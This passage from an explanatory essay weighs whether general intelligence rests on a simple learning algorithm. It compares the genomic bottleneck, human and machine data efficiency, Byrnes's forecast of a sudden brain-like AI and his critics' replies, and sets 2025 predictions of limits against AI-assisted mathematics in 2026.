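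Even a perfectly uniform cortex would be evidence about how the brain learns, not about the adult brain that results. Similarly, all of a transformer's layers share the same formula, but we can infer little from it about what they have learned.

### Innate structure through a narrow channel

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador draws a different conclusion from the small genome. Spiders build webs without being taught, and foals walk within hours of birth, so animals must inherit a lot of useful wiring. The genome has to encode all of it, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. On this view, people also begin life with rich innate structure, which the genome stores in a highly compressed form.

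In 2024, Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks by using a small "genomic" network to reproduce the weights of a large trained one (described in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, 2025). Every neuron in the large network has a barcode. The small network takes the barcodes of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them.

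In a hypothetical network, two layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them, and each neuron's number in binary serves as its 10-bit barcode. A genomic network with 20 inputs (the barcodes of two neurons), 50 hidden units and one output (the weight between them) has about 1,100 weights of its own, so it describes the million weights with about 900 times fewer numbers.

According to *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), genomic networks in experiments compressed a large network's weights by orders of magnitude and kept much of its performance. Such compression is possible only if the weights contain regularities. The result shows that skills can be inherited in a highly compressed form, but not how much of human intelligence is inherited that way.

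The 2026 paper also describes small networks grown from compact genomes by simulating development. It reports that they had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired networks. The exact figure is uncertain because only 65 of the random networks were competent and the two groups' weights came from different distributions.

A genomic bottleneck should also favour parts that an organism can reuse. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes how evolution duplicates a module and the copy later takes on a new function. Hawkins and Zador could therefore both be right if the cortex is a repeated module with useful innate biases.

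Researchers have given language models something like an innate head start. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes an experiment in which Lee and colleagues first trained a transformer to predict grids of cells that changed according to random local rules. When they then trained it on ordinary text, mathematics or code, it learned up to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from scratch. Starting with 160 million tokens of grid data helped more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the attention layers. A short program can generate such grids, so a useful bias for learning language can take very few bits to pass on.

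### The data that children and models learn from

Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood. The leading language models train on at least 50,000 times as many tokens, and perhaps 500,000 times as many. Patel and the LessWrong post also compare other skills:

| Skill | Human experience | Machine experience |
|---|---|---|
| Language | About 200 million words by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |
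| Driving | 20 to 30 hours of practice | About 200 million miles by Waymo's cars, 10 billion by Tesla's |
| StarCraft II, a strategy game | Well under a year | About 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of self-play |

Patel concludes that people learn in a fundamentally more efficient way, and Byrnes agrees that the brain needs far less data. The LessWrong post argues instead that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. For example, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects and people move.

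The post describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues that shows how much such knowledge matters. People normally finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder, people took more than 20 minutes. Similar changes made little difference to a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller version of the game, because it had no such knowledge. But the experiment can't separate what people inherit from what they learn as children.

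In a comment on the post, Byrnes replied that a fair comparison still favours the brain. He argued that if a known algorithm could spend 18 simulated years playing games and watching videos, then learn to drive in 30 hours, somebody would have used it by now, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. The post's author thought there was about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive from about two years of varied driving, but added that the network might be too big for a car's computer.

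Children also see, hear and touch things. At 10 million bits per second from one eye and a fifth more from the other, a 12-year-old has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits of visual input over 200 million waking seconds. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, at 4 bits per token. By this count, the child has received about 15 times as much data as a model trained on that text.

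This comparison can't explain much of the gap, because people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes and Patel both make this objection, as does *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which also considers whether children learn quickly because they can choose what to explore. In theory, a good choice of examples could account for the entire gap, but what children actually choose to look at doesn't seem especially informative.

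Another possible explanation is the size of the brain, since larger networks need less data. The Chinchilla scaling law, with its separate terms for weights (N) and tokens (D), shows how far this can go. Training costs are roughly proportional to N × D. When a company divides its budget in the best way between the two, the terms satisfy

α (N₀/N)^α = β (D₀/D)^β

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.285, the term for weights is about 0.84 times the term for data. In an infinitely large network the term for weights disappears, so the term for data can be 1.84 times as large without raising the loss. The network then needs about 8.5 times less data (1.84^(1/0.285)). As Patel says, that is nowhere near enough, although the calculation applies only to the kind of network the law describes.

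Part of the remaining gap exists because models learn more than a child does. A child doesn't learn organic chemistry, Portuguese and tax law from 200 million words, and a language model can't know an obscure fact unless its training data contain it. By 2022, language models were also better than people at predicting the next word. But these differences don't explain why models need so many examples of each new skill. Patel observes that a trained programmer can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill.

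Reinforcement learning agents can reduce the need for real experience by practising inside a learned model of their surroundings. EfficientZero V2, one such agent, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after the equivalent of two hours of play, but on *Private Eye* it scored about 100, while the human score was nearly 70,000. Byrnes thinks simulated practice should count as experience too. If AlphaZero had learned the rules from 100 real games and simulated the other 40 million, those 40 million would still be an important part of how it learned.

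None of this shows whether the better learner has the shorter algorithm. Solomonoff's method learns from very little data and takes a few lines to define, but it needs unlimited computing time. A brain might learn quickly because of an elegant algorithm or because evolution added hundreds of useful biases, and the genome's 0.8 gigabytes could hold either. According to the LessWrong post, most remedies for current models, such as imagined practice and synthetic data, will probably require more computation for each real example.

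### The case for a missing core

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, June 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which people have and language models lack. The brain's design has to fit in the genome, and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet without further changes to that design, people invented farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. They can also take up industrial design without needing a new kind of brain.

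Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and simulations based on these theories can't do anything useful. Byrnes concludes that a powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered. He thinks companies that build language models make up for its absence with enormous amounts of data, computing power and engineering.

Byrnes then infers that progress will be very sudden. Language models became useful early because they learn by imitating human text. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, so most of the research would happen before it could do anything impressive. After that point, Byrnes expects superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of further work, and at most about two calendar years. Developers could quickly make the system larger and faster, and run many copies that share what they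 learn.

He also expects the system to need about a thousandth of the computing power that trained GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²² operations, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could be enough. Tens of thousands of groups could then afford to train one, and governments that monitored only large data centres would miss most of them. In 2025 he guessed that the new approach would arrive in 5 to 25 years.

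These conclusions depend on more than the existence of a simple algorithm. In a reply to the essay, a commenter, Ryan, pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still needed many years to get from that core to current systems. Ryan expects early versions of a brain-like algorithm to be inefficient, so the first impressive results would come from a huge data centre, well before the algorithm could run on a gaming card.

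Ryan also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. Ryan estimated that a tenfold increase in computing power moved such a system up two to four standard deviations among human Go players. Going from a skilled player to one far better than any human would therefore take 30 to 300 times as much computing power, a noticeable but not huge step.

Another commenter argued that natural selection keeps changes that help straight away, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many improvements that were each useful by themselves. Somebody might therefore discover a few of them, build a mediocre system, and then need years to find the rest. A third commenter answered that engineers improved the steam engine gradually too, but somebody who copied a modern one piece by piece might find that it didn't work until the last piece was in place. Either could be right, and the size of the genome doesn't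 help us choose, because a genome that size could encode one big idea or twenty smaller ones.

### Whether transformers already have the core

Some of Byrnes's critics think the simple core has already been found. They argue that attention, multilayer perceptrons and gradient descent on a large amount of data are about as simple as anyone could have hoped for. One commenter suspected that people reject this because the parts of the brain they don't understand seem simpler to them than any mechanism they can read about. The commenter also cited Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist and AI researcher, who believes that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

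Other architectures perform nearly as well as transformers, which is consistent with this view but equally consistent with Byrnes's belief that all of them lack something the brain has. He notes that people keep learning throughout their lives and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

Guesses about the missing ingredient in intelligence have a poor record. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026) that many readers of Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* expected self-reference to be the key to intelligence. Roger Penrose also thought it was crucial, and argued that no computer could capture it. Aaronson wrote that by September 2026 AI systems outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, although nobody had built self-reference into them. They could also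 discuss self-reference better than most people can.

A third position is that general intelligence may be a simple procedure, but one that is useful only to a mind that already has a large model of the world. Some AI safety researchers think the core of general intelligence is the ability to plan with newly learned concepts. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of tic-tac-toe and has an hour to think will probably work out that the centre square is valuable before playing a game. In a small network, narrow tricks work better than this kind of planning, so training would never produce the general procedure. The need for a large world model would also explain why programmers haven't come across the procedure while writing ordinary software.

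Opponents of this idea think no special procedure is needed. Many animals remember, experiment and form abstractions, and people may be ahead mainly because language lets them accumulate knowledge over generations. Computer scientists have also known general planning methods for decades but have gained little from them. On either account, most of a capable mind is learned content, even if Byrnes's core algorithm fits on a page.

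### Predictions of limits, set against 2026

Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that language models would remain research tools, comparable to search engines and programming software, and would not become autonomous researchers: "I just don't think they'll get that good." In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, that he had found with the company's model Claude. By his account, he guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, which goes far beyond what a search engine does. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists the proof among several AI-assisted results from ten days of that month, and adds that people still choose the problems and supply the first strategies.

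The essay also said that imitation is naturally limited to existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how to make AI much better than that. No human knew a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the limit is at least not firm in mathematics. Mathematics has the advantage that a computer can check proofs, so reinforcement learning can reliably reward correct ones. In the summer of 2026, Byrnes still maintained in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* that most of what the models can do comes from imitation. That may be true even of a model that finds new proofs, if it combines methods it learned from human writing.

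His main test for general intelligence in 2025 was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. The mathematical results don't settle whether an AI could do this, because a company must deal for years with problems whose solutions no computer can check.

Yann LeCun made a narrower claim in 2025, shortly before leaving Meta, when he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". The Transformer article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him but finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working. His claim is now hard to test because companies have added so much reinforcement learning that no leading model relies only on scale.

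In March 2026, Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that imitating people can't teach a model to keep learning as people do. A commenter replied that the company Sakana had published methods a month earlier for quickly turning a document into a small update to a model's weights. Such updates let a model absorb new text, but this still falls short of what a person does over years of mastering a new field.

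Even if language models do have a permanent limit, progress might not pause for long. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay, applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted t years a t/(t + x) chance of lasting another x. The transformer has gone nine years without an equally important successor, so the chance of waiting at least three more years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that a successor arrives within three years. This estimate is only a rough starting point, because the only fact about AI it uses is the date of the last breakthrough. The essay adds that companies could quickly train the new system at full scale because they have already built the data centres.

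*Foom & Doom 1* also uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how a simple idea can stay hidden. Byrnes wrote that nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but that the proof might still turn out to be elegant. The first version of Alpöge and Claude's proof ran to 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and a version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later. The first solution to a hard problem can evidently be hundreds of times longer than necessary, and the same could be true of the first recipe for general learning. But 76,000 lines is still long, and nobody knows how much shorter the proof can get.
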